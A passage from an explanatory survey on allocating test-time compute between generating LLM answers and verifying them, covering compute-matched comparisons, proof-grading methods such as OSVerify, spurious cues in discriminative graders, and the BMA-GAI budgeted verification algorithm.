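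Those gains don't account for the compute used by the extra calls. At equal budgets, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best choice on GPQA and 1.7 below it on MATH-500. Always using one call scored 2.6 points below on GPQA but only 0.1 below on MATH-500. Iyengar therefore recommends using a small labelled pilot to choose the split between answers and calls. On new GPQA questions, that method came within 0.02 points of the best split, compared with 1.2 for a rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues' growth rates.

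An operator can also run the compute-heavy verifier only on promising answers. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) ranks answers with a reward model that uses less compute, then verifies only the top ones and draws more if none passes. To reach the same success rate, the best fixed plan needed 2.9 times as much compute on mathematics problems and 5.5 times as much on programming problems. These figures cover only problems where at least one sampled answer was correct.

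Another option is to give the solver a higher token limit on its first attempt. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model up to 4,096 tokens per problem, and it solved 59.0% of MATH-500. Having the model check and revise every answer raised this to 75.5%, using an average of 8,125 tokens per problem. Raising the first limit to 8,192 tokens instead gave 76.0%, using an average of 5,124.

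Most of the benefit of checking came from attempts that the token limit had cut off. On GSM8K's school word problems, checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 cut-off attempts, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 completed ones. A study that compares a judge with a solver under a tight token limit will therefore overstate the judge's value.

### What changes when the work is finished?

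A teacher marking an essay or a company auditing messages it has already sent can't replace a bad answer with a better one. Compute saved on judging can go only to other items or uses, so Singhi and colleagues' advice to draw more answers no longer applies. The hybrids also lose their advantage, because with a single answer there is no vote to combine with the score.

Discriminative verifiers may still be good graders, even though picking the answer with the highest score worked poorly. Picking the highest of 32 scores favours whichever wrong answer the verifier overrates most, while a grader applies one threshold to each item.

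Mathematical proofs are a useful test because they have no short answer to vote on. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares ways of using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to grade finished proofs. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
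| One judge call | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judge calls | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

OSVerify uses one component to propose errors in the proof and another to validate them, and it beat voting at every matched token budget. Extra judging compute clearly helped here, partly because 16 votes give a graded score, on which a threshold can be set, while one verdict is only a pass or a fail. The exact percentages are uncertain because the three sets have only 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows only one or two wrong rejections in each.

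Discriminative graders can seem better at grading finished work than they are. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on embeddings of problems and proofs. It graded 75.3% of a test set correctly, over 5 points better than Claude Sonnet 4. But a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" and a line of dashes reached 65.1%, ahead of GPT-4.1. The rule worked because language models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote more correct proofs also used dashes to separate sections. The classifier would do very well on a plot of accuracy against compute, although it may detect little about whether a proof is valid. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend adding a test that has, for each problem, equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model.

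### Dividing a checking budget among finished answers

*Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the answers are fixed and the whole budget goes to checking them. Each answer has to pass several verifiers that use different amounts of budget per call, and the aim is to certify as many good answers as possible. If a verifier uses c units of budget per call and an answer's average score is d above the passing threshold, the budget needed to certify the answer on that verifier is roughly proportional to c/d². An answer 0.1 above the threshold therefore needs about 16 times as much budget as one 0.4 above it. The paper's algorithm, BMA-GAI, estimates these amounts as it runs and works on the answers that look likely to need the least budget to certify.

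The test of BMA-GAI used one answer from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to each of 100 GSM8K questions. Of the three verifiers, the one that used the least compute checked that the text contained a final answer. The second had the same Qwen model solve the question again and compared the results. The third, which used the most compute, compared the answer with the majority of five new solutions. BMA-GAI certified more correct answers than an even split of the budget or a version that ignored how much compute each verifier used. Two of the three verifiers draw more answers, so sampling can still help to grade finished work if the question has a definite answer.

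The guarantee requires many calls. Xue and colleagues certify an answer on a verifier once the answer's average over n calls, minus √((2/n) × ln(4Dn²/δ)), reaches the threshold of 0.5. D is the number of answer–verifier pairs, here 300, and δ is the accepted risk of any false certification. At the 2% risk used in their simulations, an answer that passes every time still needs about 170 calls to each verifier, or more than 1,000 new solutions in total. The experiment replayed stored results instead of making new calls. Like ROBIN-HOOD, BMA-GAI can't correct a mistake that a verifier makes every time.
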